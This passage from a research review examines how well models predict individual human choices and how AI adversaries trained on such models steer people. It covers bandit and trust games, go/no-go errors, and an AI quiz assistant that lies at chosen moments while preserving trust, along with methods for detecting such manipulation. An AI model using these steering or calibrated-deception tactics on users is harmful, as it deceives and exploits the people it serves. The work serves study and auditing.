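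The added weights were also not personal, because Modecrua and colleagues trained one set for each customer segment, such as people at the same stage of life. They report that separate weights for each customer can do better when there are 80 to 300 examples to learn from, but most customers don't have enough history. When the model with segment weights had to tell a customer's real shopping trip from a decoy, it was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 81.2% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that this task may need finer individual detail than segment weights can provide.

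In a trial with 662 customers, the segment weights improved predictions of purchases by 15.2 percentage points but predictions of responses to promotions by only 2.7. The promotion result is the closest the trial comes to testing whether a shop could steer customers, because the shop controls its promotions.

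## How much knowing the person improves prediction

A full personal record improved digital twins' predictions only slightly, but the twins had to predict reactions to unfamiliar questions. Luo and colleagues tested how much personal data helps on an easier problem, using networks trained on dozens of each person's choices in the same game.

### The same network with and without the player's identity

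The data come from the horizon task, in which players make four forced choices and then either one or six free ones. The dataset combines several earlier studies and covers 1,392 people aged 10 to 74. More than half of its 1,270,695 trials were forced choices. The main analyses predict only the first free choice of each game, which leaves about 169,000 choices, or roughly 120 per person. At that point, players have the same amount of information about the machines in both types of game, and only the number of remaining choices differs.

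The baseline was a logistic model, which gives the probability of choosing the left machine as:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(D + I + S)/N))

D is how many more points the left machine has given than the right, on average, so far. I is a bonus for the machine the player knows less about (negative if that is the right-hand machine), and S is the player's preference for the left side. N is decision noise, and a higher N brings the probability closer to 50%. Luo and colleagues fitted I, S and N once for everybody and then separately for each person. They also trained seven types of neural network, first without identifying the player and then with a code for each participant.

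| Model | Accuracy with one free choice | Accuracy with six free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic model, one fit for everybody | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Logistic model, separate fit for each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks without identity (average) | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Networks with identity (average) | 81.9% | 75.9% |

Including the player's identity improved the networks' accuracy by 0.8 percentage points in short games and 2.8 in long ones. A larger gain in long games is plausible because players with six choices left can differ in how much they explore, whereas those with one choice left, as in short games, have little reason to choose anything but the machine that looks better. The gain in short games is within the margin of error, and both figures are approximate because Luo and colleagues split the data differently for the two sets of networks.

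Fitting the logistic model to each person made its predictions slightly worse in short games and slightly better in long ones, with no overall benefit. Each fit estimated three parameters from only about 50 choices, so estimation errors probably offset any gain from modeling the individual. Hierarchical fitting might have done better. The networks had an advantage because they learned the game from everyone's choices and only had to learn how each person differed.

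Accuracy can understate the value of knowing the person. Suppose one player takes the better-looking machine 95% of the time and another takes it 65% of the time. A pooled model that forecasts 80% for both is as accurate as a model that knows each player's rate, because both always predict the better-looking machine. But knowing the rates lowers the average negative log-likelihood from 0.50 to 0.42. Luo and colleagues' best network given each player's identity scored 0.43 on this measure, compared with 0.54 for the logistic model. They don't report this score for networks without identity, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing the player.

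### Noise or a missed pattern

Even when given the player's identity, the networks mispredicted almost a quarter of the long games. The usual explanation is random exploration, in which people choose more erratically when they have time to benefit from a lucky discovery. The logistic model represents this as a higher N. If the left machine leads by 8 points and the player has no other preferences, the chance of choosing it is 73% when N is 8 and 62% when N is 16.

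But N may also include patterns that the equation is too rigid to express. If long games contain more of these patterns, a flexible network's accuracy should improve more in long games than in short ones.

The gap in accuracy between short and long games was 7.5 percentage points for the pooled logistic model and 8.0 for the pooled networks. Fitting the logistic model to each person reduced the gap to about six points, as did giving the networks each person's identity. Some of the apparent randomness was therefore due to differences between people, but the networks' extra flexibility did not reduce the rest of the gap.

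Luo and colleagues also checked whether the gap came from experience with the game. Networks trained and tested only on each player's first game still had a gap of 7.5 points, so boredom and strategies that players developed later can't fully explain it. Within long games, choices became more predictable toward the end, which fits the idea that people stop exploring when they have less time to use what they find.

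Another check was less informative. Networks that carried their memory from one game to the next had a gap of only 5.4 points between short and long games, but the gap was smaller because they did worse in short games (78.4%), not because they did better in long ones (73.0%). Their memory also contained only the forced choices and payouts from earlier games, not the player's free choices, so they could not adapt to the individual.

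The evidence for real choice noise is good, but it can't rule out unmeasured causes. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gap does not by itself prove that the choices were irreducibly random. They had no data on where players were looking, whether they were fidgeting, or how alert or bored they were. If a player picks whichever machine they happen to look at first, the choice has a cause that a record of choices and rewards can't reveal. The researchers suggest adding eye tracking, video, pupil size and heart rate. A system with a camera might therefore predict some people better than one that sees only their choices.

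### Whether a person's parameters last

Luo and colleagues' networks predicted games from the same record they had trained on, so the test didn't show whether what they had learned about a player would still hold weeks later. Researchers study this through test-retest reliability. They measure the same people twice and check how well the second set of results preserves the differences between people in the first. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, defines reliability as a share of variance:

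reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of measurement error)

If people's true learning rates have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the measurement error does too, then reliability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01), or 0.5. Two measurements of the same people should also correlate at 0.5 if their true learning rates don't change.

Real people do change, which lowers the correlation further. Comparing them with simulated players, as in parameter recovery, helps separate real change from fitting error. Schaaf and colleagues had 69 people play a two-armed bandit twice, five weeks apart. With hierarchical fitting, the learning rates for gains and for losses both had a reliability of 0.22. For simulated players whose parameters never changed, the reliabilities were 0.62 and 0.86, so fitting error alone doesn't explain the low reliability in real people. Either people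 learned differently the second time, or the model was a poor description of how they learned.

Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, found the opposite. Fifty participants played a bandit game with four options whose payoffs drifted, then played it again two weeks later. The learning rates for rewards and punishments both had good reliability. The shorter interval may explain part of the difference, but the game and the model also differed.

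Two larger studies looked beyond learning rates. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (Schurr, Reznik and colleagues, 2024) reported on 90 people who completed seven tasks every week for 12 weeks, including a two-armed bandit and choices between lottery tickets. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk-taking from 579,114 respondents.

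Reliability limits how well one measurement can predict the next. If the correlation between them is r, the best simple forecast is the group average plus r times the person's distance from that average. Compared with predicting the group average for everyone, this reduces the typical error by 1 − √(1 − r²). The last column below applies that formula to the reported reliabilities:

| Study | Measurement | Reliability | Reduction in error |
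|---|---|---|---|
| Schaaf and colleagues | Learning rates in a bandit game | 0.22 | 2% |
| Schaaf and colleagues | Inverse temperature in the same game | 0.42 | 9% |
| Schurr and colleagues | Three parameters in a bandit game | 0.49 to 0.62 | 13% to 22% |
| Schurr and colleagues | Attitude to risk in lotteries | 0.95 | 69% |
| Bagaïni and colleagues | Risk-taking in behavioral tasks | 0.25 | 3% |
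| Bagaïni and colleagues | Self-reported willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 21% |

A reliability of 0.5 removes only 13% of the error. Predictions of choices can improve even less, because knowing a parameter exactly may barely change the forecast. The slow and fast learners in the earlier example had very different learning rates, but after a win and a loss their chances of choosing left again were 74% and 69%.

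The two estimates for risk-taking, 0.95 and 0.25, probably differ so much partly because of how Schurr and colleagues fitted their models. Their hierarchical model treats a person's 12 sessions as related, so the other weeks help to determine each week's estimate. When they treated the sessions as unrelated, reliability fell for every parameter, and most of the values were poor. The 0.95 therefore doesn't show what a company could learn from a single visit. Bagaïni and colleagues' figure of 0.25 covers many different tasks, some much shorter.

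The analysis also suggests that asking people about risk can be more informative than watching them gamble in an experiment. Questions about how often people do risky things had an average reliability of 0.60, about the same as questions about their willingness to take risks, and questions about smoking reached 0.91. But the different kinds of measure agreed poorly, so a reliable answer about smoking may be a poor predictor of how somebody invests.

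Some changes over time are predictable. Schurr and colleagues found that practice affected almost every parameter, and in the bandit game people became better at choosing the machine with the higher expected value. Mood had smaller effects on a few parameters. For example, people in a better mood made less consistent choices between money now and money later. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* reports a faster practice effect. Participants' sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled between the first session and one three days later, while their automatic tendencies to approach rewards and avoid punishments weakened. A model can correct for a change like this if it affects everybody in much the same way, but it needs fresh data from a person to account for a change peculiar to them.

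Simple habits may be more stable over time than the parameters of a learning model. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* retested 175 people after six weeks on three bandit games, including a shorter version of the horizon task. How often a person switched machines had a reliability of 0.56 to 0.69, higher than any parameter in the original models. Schaaf and colleagues found the same pattern, with reliabilities of about 0.5 for staying after a win and switching after a loss.

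The horizon task's measures were especially unreliable. The standard analysis measures exploration as the difference between a player's behavior in long and short games. The reliability of this difference was 0.11 for how much less the player favored the machine with the better average in long games, and 0.30 for how much more the player chose the less familiar machine. Subtracting one noisy estimate from another removes much of what is stable about the person but keeps the errors in both. Using only the long games raised the first reliability to 0.61 but lowered the second to 0.18.

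When the researchers combined all three games, they got a common measure of how strongly each person followed the better average, and it correlated 0.78 between sessions. So some part of how people explore appears to be stable, but one short game measures it poorly. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) found weaker consistency in reasoning problems. People's answers on a retest were closer to their own earlier answers than to other people's, but this explained only a small part of the variation.

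### Strong biases that don't tell people apart

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* notes that the paradox, in which a robust effect is poor at telling people apart, is common in cognitive tasks. Krajcsi gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people name the color of a word's ink. They find it harder to name blue ink when the word is "red" than when it is "blue".

Suppose that the mismatch slows people by 100 milliseconds on average, and that each person's measured delay has an error with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The table compares a group whose members are nearly identical with one whose members differ a lot:

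| Standard deviation of true delays | Standard deviation of measured delays | Average delay divided by that spread | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 21 ms | 4.9 | 0.06 |
| 40 ms | 45 ms | 2.2 | 0.80 |

The effect is easier to show in the first group, but its members' measurements differ mostly because of error, so the differences are nearly useless for identifying who is most affected.

Anchoring may be a bias of this kind. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, asked 78 people to estimate quantities after considering a number that was too high or too low. For example, before estimating the percentage of smokers in Germany (28%), some considered 50% and others 16%. Although the researchers had explained anchoring and asked participants to resist it, the anchors shifted the average estimates on 14 of 17 questions.

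They then scored each person's susceptibility to the anchor in four ways and checked whether the scores were consistent across questions. Three of the scores had a reliability of zero, and the fourth was only 0.15. A person who followed the anchor on one question was hardly more likely than others to follow it on the next. This doesn't prove that everyone is equally susceptible, because the questions covered very different subjects and people who know a subject well need the anchor less. But a seller could use a high starting price on every customer without knowing which customers it affects most.

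*The heuristics-and-biases inventory* reviewed attempts to measure 41 biases in individuals. It found that, where researchers had checked, a person's answers to different questions about the same bias usually agreed fairly well. Reliability was most often above 0.70, and it reached 0.97 for one 26-question measure of preferring smaller rewards now to larger ones later. However, these figures compare answers from a single sitting. Only two of the studies had tested people again later, and 11 of the biases had only been tested with single questions.

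### A personal bias that lasts for months

The unexplained preferences that Lebovich and colleagues called idiosyncratic choice biases are unusually stable. *Rooted in Choice*, by one of those researchers, describes two follow-up experiments that tested how long such biases last and whether feedback can change them.

In one experiment, people completed the same perceptual task twice without learning whether their answers were right. Their biases in the two sessions were strongly correlated, even when the sessions were 8 or 22 months apart.

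The other experiment added a session in between, with feedback after every choice that nudged participants towards a particular option. The feedback shifted their choices, and the effect was still there a day later. After a month it had halved, and the researchers estimate that after five months it would fall to 1% of its original size. Participants' choices also resembled their original bias more closely a month after the feedback than a day after it, so they seemed to be returning to their old habits, not just forgetting the feedback.

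The researchers suspect that these biases come from random differences in how each person's brain is wired. In their simulations, decision circuits built by the same statistical rules still favored different options. The quick return of the old biases fits this explanation, but a single session of feedback can't rule out that the biases are habits people acquired over many years.

*Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans* also found stable personal biases. In 25 mice tested 146 days apart, the earlier pattern of biases accounted for 96% of the variation in the later one. In 14 people, it accounted for 45%, although their tests were on consecutive days.

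Such a bias is useful for prediction because a system can measure it once and use it for months. *Rooted in Choice* recommends that designers of personalized systems do this, and argues that measuring an existing bias may be more effective than trying to change it. Someone who wants to steer a person could also use the bias, for example by putting the option they want chosen on the side the person already favors.

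Knowing a person's preferences improves prediction more when the alternatives are close in value. Suppose that, in Luo and colleagues' equation, a player has a decision noise of 8 and a preference for the left side worth 4 points. If the two machines look equally good, this preference raises the chance of choosing left from 50% to 62%. If the left machine is ahead by 30 points, it raises the chance only from 98% to 99%.

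## Training an adversary against a model of human choice

Someone who knows that a player favors the left-hand side can put an option there, but steering the player through a whole game also requires reacting to wins, losses and switches. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained AI agents to do this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. The agents practiced against a recurrent network that simulated the person.

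### From a choice model to an adversary

The method has three stages:

1. Train a recurrent network to predict people's choices in an ordinary version of the game.
2. Freeze the network's weights and train an adversary to steer the network.
3. Let the adversary run the game for new people.

The networks in the first stage were small. Dezfouli and colleagues tried 3, 5, 8 and 10 units and kept the size that best predicted held-out data. They used 10 units for people playing a two-armed bandit.

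In the second stage of the bandit experiment, the adversary decided before each of the network's choices whether to assign a reward to the left option, the right option, both or neither. It earned a point whenever the network chose the target option. Its inputs were the network's hidden state, the network's current choice probabilities, the trial number and the number of rewards already assigned to each option. It learned to estimate from these inputs how many points each move would bring over the rest of the game. It had to plan ahead because it had a limited number of rewards to assign.

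The researchers trained the adversary against a network because training it against people would have been far too slow. The longest training runs had 900,000 steps. If each step had needed a new human choice, one run of that length would have required 9,000 games of 100 choices each, and the researchers tried 18 combinations of settings.

In the third stage, the network stopped making choices and only tracked the person's choices. After each one, it updated its hidden state and passed that state to the adversary, which then set the next rewards, a process called closed-loop steering.

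### Steering a bandit player

The bandit game came from Dan and Loewenstein's competition and had 100 trials, with exactly 25 rewards for each option. To enforce this, the program assigned no more rewards to an option once it had received 25. If an option had as many rewards left as there were trials left, the program assigned it a reward on every remaining trial.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on existing records from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 new people recruited online. The new players chose the target option 70% of the time on average. When the adversary played against the network, it chose the target option 76.4% of the time.

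Equal numbers of rewards can produce a large preference because players only see the outcome of the option they choose. Suppose a player chooses the target option on 80% of trials. If the timing of the rewards is unrelated to the player's choices, the player will see about 20 of the target's 25 rewards and about 5 of the other option's 25. An adversary that can predict the player's choices can widen this gap by placing the target's rewards on trials when the player will probably choose the target, and using up the other option's rewards on trials when the player probably won't choose it.

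In simulated games, the adversary began by rewarding the target option several times in a row. Once the player had settled on the target, the adversary rewarded it less often, which saved rewards without changing the player's preference much. If the player started choosing the other option, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. In one game, the simulated player tended to try the other option once and then return to the target. The adversary therefore waited for that try to fail and put a reward on the other option immediately afterwards, when the player was unlikely to see it.

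The experiment compared the 70% with the 50% that would result from choosing both options equally often. It did not include a group that faced a simple schedule, such as one with all the target's rewards at the start. It therefore shows that the adversary steered people, but not how much of the effect required a trained model. The stakes were also very low. Participants received 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward they found.

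### Training against the wrong player

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to steer simulated Q-learners. They fitted a recurrent network to the choices of 1,000 Q-learners and then trained the adversary on that network, the same procedure they had used for people. The adversary reached a target share of 73.4% against the Q-learners. Dan and Loewenstein had achieved a similar result with the same simulated players, but their method required knowing the Q-learners' equations, whereas the adversary was trained using only a network fitted to choices.

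The two adversaries used different tactics. Against Q-learners, a few early rewards on the target were enough to keep its share of choices at 70% to 80%, as long as the other option gave no rewards. The adversary saved most of the other option's rewards for near the end, when it also rewarded the target more often to offset them.

The researchers then swapped the adversaries:

| Adversary trained to steer | Player in the test | Target share |
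|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Q-learners | Network trained on Q-learners | 73.8% |
| Q-learners | Network trained on people | 58.1% |
| People | Network trained on people | 76.4% |
| People | Network trained on Q-learners | 55.2% |
| People | New people | 70% |

Only the last row involved real people. Against each network, the adversary trained on a different kind of player did 18 to 19 percentage points worse than the one trained on the same kind. The adversaries had therefore learned something specific to the kind of player they trained on, not just a trick that works on anything that learns from rewards.

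Some of the loss may come from the adversary misreading the player rather than using the wrong tactics. Dezfouli and colleagues' supplement gives the network for people ten units and the one for Q-learners five, so neither adversary could have used the other network's hidden state as input without some conversion. If each adversary kept its original network to track the new player, the hidden state it received would have described that player less accurately.

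The result is also a reason to be cautious about using Q-learning as a stand-in for people. An adversary that looks effective against a reward-learning model may do much worse against real players, even though the model and the players learn from the same wins and losses. The 58.1% is only an estimate of how much worse, because a network simulated the players in that test.

### Steering without watching the player

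The second experiment used a go/no-go task, which tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. Participants saw 350 shapes in quick succession. They had to press the space bar for a common shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape had to appear on 10% of trials, but the adversary could choose which ones. Its goal was to cause as many mistakes as possible.

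This adversary was open-loop, meaning that nothing a participant did could affect the order of the shapes. Its only inputs were the trial number and how many shapes of each kind it had already shown. Dezfouli and colleagues still trained it against a recurrent network, which they had trained on data from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order.

The 139 people who faced the adversary made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, 23% more than the 9.5 made when the order was random. The researchers consider any significant change an achievement in such a sparse task because the adversary could only rearrange two shapes.

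The adversary's main tactic was to spread the rare shapes over the whole session but put more of them towards the end. In the training data, people became more likely to press by mistake as the session went on, perhaps because they were tired or had stopped paying attention. Putting all the rare shapes at the end would probably have backfired, because participants would then have had to stay alert for only a short time.

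Two features of the experiment make the size of the effect uncertain. The researchers collected the random-order data before the adversarial data, instead of assigning people to the two conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also analyzed only participants with fewer than 32 errors. This excluded people who weren't trying, but it could also have excluded the people the adversary affected most.

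The experiment is nevertheless good evidence that a system can exploit a weakness without modeling any one person. Loss of concentration over a long session is a shared bias, so the adversary needed only a pooled model to find when it was greatest.

### Taking the most or sharing equally

The third experiment was a trust game played for small amounts of real money. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and gives any number of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the gift, and the trustee then returns as much of it as they like. If the investor gives 10 units, the trustee receives 30 and must return a third of them for the investor to break even.

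People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, which could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled investment. For the training data, 232 people played with a partner that chose at random. Dezfouli and colleagues call this partner a "random investor", but it must have been the trustee, since people were the investors. In these games, people generally invested more after a larger repayment.

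The researchers trained two adversaries against a single network that had learned from these records. One earned points for the money it kept in each round. The other received no points during the game, and at the end it lost points for any difference between the two players' total earnings.

The first adversary, playing the trustee, had to give up money early to earn more later. Suppose an investor who has been giving 10 units, which reach the trustee as 30, would give 20 after a generous repayment. Returning 75% of the first 30 units costs the trustee 22.5, but the next gift is then worth 60 instead of 30. A trustee who keeps all of that second gift ends up 7.5 units ahead of one who kept everything both times. The adversary learned a strategy of this kind, making high repayments early on, especially to people who had invested very little, then cutting them sharply and returning nothing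 in the last round.

The adversary trained to equalize earnings also needed people to invest. If an investor gives 4 units, the trustee receives 12 and the investor still has 16, so even a trustee who returns nothing ends up with less. If the investor gives 10, returning a third leaves both players with 20. This adversary therefore also made high repayments early to encourage larger investments, but it later shared the proceeds instead of keeping them.

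Both adversaries worked on new people. The first adversary played against 209 participants and earned significantly more than the random trustee or the equalizing adversary did. The equalizing adversary played against 155 participants, and the gap between the players' earnings was smaller than in either of the other conditions.

Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to exploitation, because the first adversary's profits came from money participants could have kept. It is also unusually direct evidence that one choice model can serve opposite purposes, since the same model of the investor worked for training an adversary to seek either a profit or a fair outcome.

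### How personal the steering was

For each game, Dezfouli and colleagues used one set of network weights for all players, with no identity codes. The network and the adversary had no information about a player at the start of a game, so they treated two people the same way if they made the same choices and saw the same outcomes. They adapted to individuals only through the hidden state.

This is in-context adaptation, which can be useful. A simulated player who tried the other option once and then returned to the target received a different pattern of rewards from one who kept choosing the target. But the same network, with the same weights, produced both players, and they behaved differently because their games had diverged by chance. The example therefore shows the adversary reacting to recent play rather than identifying a lasting trait.

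The study also doesn't measure how much this reacting contributed to the 70%. Researchers could test this by recording the sequence of rewards that the adversary produced for one person and playing it back to another. Both players would get the same rewards, but the sequence would have responded only to the first player's choices. If the second player chose the target nearly as often, most of the effect would come from habits that people share. This test would do for steering what Asano and colleagues did when they swapped one participant's record for another's.

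Giving the network an identity code or a long personal history might make an adversary more effective, especially at the start of a game. But no adversary in these experiments had such information, so the experiments provide no evidence of how much it would help.

### Leaving the range of the training data

An adversary looks for sequences of rewards that make the network choose the target. Some of these will work on people too, and others will work only because the network mispredicts how people would react. Training can't separate the two kinds, because the adversary's score is the same either way.

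Suppose an adversary compares 100 schedules that would all produce a target share of 65% in real people. The network's forecasts are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest forecast will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the adversary will choose a schedule with a forecast share of about 78% and a real share of 65%. This overestimate tends to grow as the adversary searches through more schedules.

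The errors are likely to be largest in situations that rarely or never occur in ordinary play, and an adversary has reason to create those situations. Dezfouli and colleagues describe this as extrapolation error, a known problem in reinforcement learning from recorded data. They kept their networks small partly to limit it.

The drop from 76.4% in simulation to 70% in people is consistent with this problem, and the trust-game adversaries also did slightly worse against people than in simulation. The researchers suggest the drop may also have occurred because the people who supplied the training data differed from those in the test. The experiments can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the loss was modest, so the network's forecasts must have remained fairly accurate under the adversary's schedules.

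One remedy is to test the adversary on people, add the new records to the training data, retrain the network, train another adversary and repeat. Dezfouli and colleagues propose this for designing experiments and conjecture that the process would often settle on a schedule that produces the desired behavior. An online service could readily do the same, because every attempt to steer its users would generate more data on how they respond.

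An agent can discover a new way to influence people from recordings of ordinary behavior, provided that the recordings include the responses the tactic depends on. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied agents that learn to influence people directly from recorded interactions, without a simulated person to practice on. In its example, a robot and a person cook together. By combining parts of different recordings, the robot could learn that putting a plate next to the person might prompt them to start serving the food. The agents found ways to influence people that did not appear in the training data, even when nobody in the recordings had tried to influence anyone.

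### An AI teammate that gives wrong answers

No direct replication of the three experiments appears to have been published. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test, in *Learning to Lie*. They also built a model of people's behavior and trained an agent against it, but the task was a quiz.

Seventy-five university students played in 25 teams of three, and each team had an AI assistant. In every round, each student answered a trivia question, saw the others' answers and the assistant's, and then divided points among the four of them according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points that went to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and was right 75% of the time. For the last 15, it chose when to give a wrong answer to lower the team's score. When it lied, it agreed with the student who had been most accurate so far, if that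 student was also wrong.

The assistant would have lost its influence if it lied too often, so it needed to predict how the team's trust would change. Musaffar and colleagues tried two models. One was a short equation in which trust rises with each right answer and falls with each wrong one. The other was a neural network that used the round number, who was right in the current round, and how often each member had been right in the previous five rounds.

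Scores fell significantly for the 13 teams that faced the assistant with the neural network. They also fell for the 12 teams that faced the assistant with the equation, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05).

By itself, the fall in scores is weak evidence that the assistant steered teams skillfully. A team with a 75% accurate assistant will usually do worse if the assistant starts giving more wrong answers, even at random moments, and there was no group with an assistant that lied at random. The comparison between the two attacks is more informative, since it suggests that a better forecast of trust led to more damage. But the two assistants also had different goals and planned differently. The assistant that used the equation tried to widen the gap between the team's expected score with and without its help, and it simulated the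 game to the end. The assistant that used the neural network tried to minimize the team's score and looked only five rounds ahead.

Teams soon grew suspicious of both assistants and gave their answers fewer points as the mistakes accumulated, although by then the assistants had already done some damage. Participants learned the correct answer after every round, which people asking an assistant for advice often don't. Musaffar and colleagues note that their model depends on this immediate feedback and is best suited to games like this one.

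### Looking for traces of an adversary

If steering changes how people respond to outcomes, a choice model fitted to their behavior might reveal it. George, Iyer and colleagues looked for such changes in a two-armed bandit and a go/no-go task, using recurrent networks with only four units (*Attractor Inversion*, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026).

Their method relies on fixed points. Suppose a player keeps choosing the same option and keeps getting nothing. The network's hidden state changes after each loss, but it may eventually settle at a value that further losses don't alter. That value is a fixed point, which corresponds to a lasting preference between the two options. George and colleagues express the preference in logits, or log-odds, where zero means indifference and values further from zero mean stronger preferences.

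In the bandit task, the fixed point for repeated losses on one option rose from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under an adversary, which is a change in probability from 44% to 75%. The fixed points for repeated wins did not change significantly. If positive values favor the losing option, people who faced the adversary had become willing to stay with that option despite losing. That would fit Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which rewarded the target option less often once players had settled on it.

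In one of the paper's two published abstracts, George and colleagues conclude that adversaries change only specific parts of a person's decision process. In the other, they conclude from the same numbers that adversaries reshape all of it. The lack of a significant change after wins fits the first interpretation better.

It's also unclear whether the people had changed or only their circumstances. A network fitted to play under unusual rewards can end up with different weights even if the players' habits are the same as before. In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for the rare shape moved from −2.81 to +1.32, or from 6% to 79% in probability, which seems far larger than the effect of Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which caused two extra errors. But a fixed point describes what would happen if the same shape appeared again and again, and a shape that appears on only one trial in ten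 almost never appears in long runs, so the network may be extrapolating to a situation that no participant experienced.

### Whether a baseline predicts susceptibility

In *Attractor Inversion*, George and colleagues report that a person's fixed points before any manipulation predict how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86 logits per logit. If this is right, someone could use records of ordinary behavior to identify the people who are easiest to steer, or who most need protection.

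However, a correlation of this kind can arise when there is nothing to predict. Suppose everyone in a group rolls a die twice, and each person's "change" is the second roll minus the first. People who start with a six can only stay the same or fall, and people who start with a one can only stay the same or rise. Their starting points will therefore be negatively correlated with their changes, even though the first roll has no influence on the second.

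In *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022) generated random, unrelated "before" and "after" scores for 50 imaginary people and found a correlation of −0.67 between the first score and the change. When the two sets of scores have equal spreads, the correlation averages −0.71 over many repetitions.

The problem has misled medical researchers. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to work better in patients who started with very high blood pressure. The pattern disappeared when researchers analyzed the data appropriately.

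Whether it affects the slope of −0.60 depends on how George and colleagues measured susceptibility. The slope's units suggest that they measured it as the change in a person's fixed point, in logits, from ordinary to adversarial play. If so, the two published figures are enough to work out how closely the starting and final values were related.

With a slope of −0.86, a person who starts 1 logit higher than somebody else changes by 0.86 less, and so finishes only 0.14 higher. Dividing the slope by the correlation shows that the changes were about 1.43 times as spread out as the starting values. The final values were therefore about 1.15 times as spread out as the starting values, and the correlation between starting and final values was only about 0.12. The starting value thus accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variation in final values.

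*Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* includes a formula for the correlation between baseline and change that would appear even if the starting and final values were unrelated. With the observed spreads, that correlation would have been −0.65, slightly stronger than the reported −0.60.

Lega and colleagues discuss several corrections. One is to correlate the change with the average of the starting and final values, rather than with the starting value alone. For the figures above, this gives a correlation of about +0.14, which is small and in the opposite direction. This correction can mislead if measurement error is larger in one condition than in the other. But by this measure, the published numbers provide almost no evidence that a baseline predicts who will end up most strongly steered.

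The original correlation could still be true. If an adversary brings everyone to roughly the same place, those who start furthest away will move the most. But someone trying to steer people usually cares more about where they end up than how far they move.

George and colleagues also describe 36% of people as resistant and report that these people were close to indifferent at baseline. The same artifact could produce this pattern. People with extreme first measurements tend to show large changes, so those who change little will mostly have started near the middle of the group, which here was close to indifference.

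A better test would measure everyone twice and assign only half of them to an adversary for the second session. If baseline measurements predicted change equally well in the half that played an ordinary game both times, steering would not explain the prediction.

George and colleagues propose using their method to audit online services. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's behavior, find the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and treat a shift outside the natural range as a sign of manipulation. This requires an accurate network for each user, which took hundreds or thousands of choices in Ji-An and colleagues' animal experiments, but it doesn't depend on predicting susceptibility. The auditor would also need to know how much fixed points shift with practice alone, since Schurr and colleagues found that practice changed almost every parameter they measured.

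## Whether better prediction brings better steering

Dezfouli and colleagues' bandit adversary used only one model of human choice, so its success can't show whether a more accurate model would have steered people better. The competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in 2019 is a closer test, because entrants used different choice models, or intuition alone, to steer people in the same game.

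### The Choice Engineering Competition

Entrants had 25 rewards to place on each option over 100 choices. The organizers judged fixed schedules in a static track and, separately, programs that reacted to each player in a dynamic track.

The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person faced one entry, and as results came in, they assigned more people to the best-performing entries.

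The rules allow about 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules, so searching through them requires a simulated player. When they announced the competition, Dan and Loewenstein showed how much depends on simulating the right kind of player. Their test player was a simulated Q-learner, and they designed schedules for it using either Q-learning or a rival choice model called CATIE:

| How they designed the rewards | Target share for the Q-learner |
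|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: target's rewards first, other option's last | 55% |
| Fixed schedule, using Q-learning | 64% |
| Fixed schedule, using CATIE | 53% |
| Adaptive program, using Q-learning | 70% |
| Adaptive program, using CATIE | 52% |

Designing with the wrong model was slightly worse than using no model. Dezfouli and colleagues' mismatched adversaries also lost much of their effect. The designer knows which model is right for a simulated player, while the competition tested which model was close enough to right for real people.

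### The winning fixed schedule

A schedule based on CATIE won the static track. Plonsky and Erev introduced CATIE in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017), and the name stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. The last three are simple descriptions of what players sometimes do: expect a recent rise or fall in payoffs to continue (trend), repeat their last choice whatever it paid (inertia), or try another option, especially after a surprise (exploration).

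A player using the contingent average looks for patterns by recalling earlier plays that followed the same recent outcomes, then picks whatever paid best on those plays. Suppose a machine pays on every third play, and a player has seen a win, two losses, another win and two more losses. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.3 that started at zero values the machine at only 0.20, because the two losses since the last win have lowered its estimate. A player using the contingent average remembers that the previous pair of losses came just before a win, and expects the machine to pay next.

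Plonsky and Erev had evidence that people behave in ways Q-learning can't explain. After a rare win from a risky option, people were fairly likely to choose that option again at once. They were least likely to choose it one trial later, and then increasingly likely for about 15 trials. In ordinary Q-learning, the effect of a win is strongest immediately and then fades. CATIE reproduced this pattern, and it also accounted for the data from an earlier prediction tournament better than the leading models.

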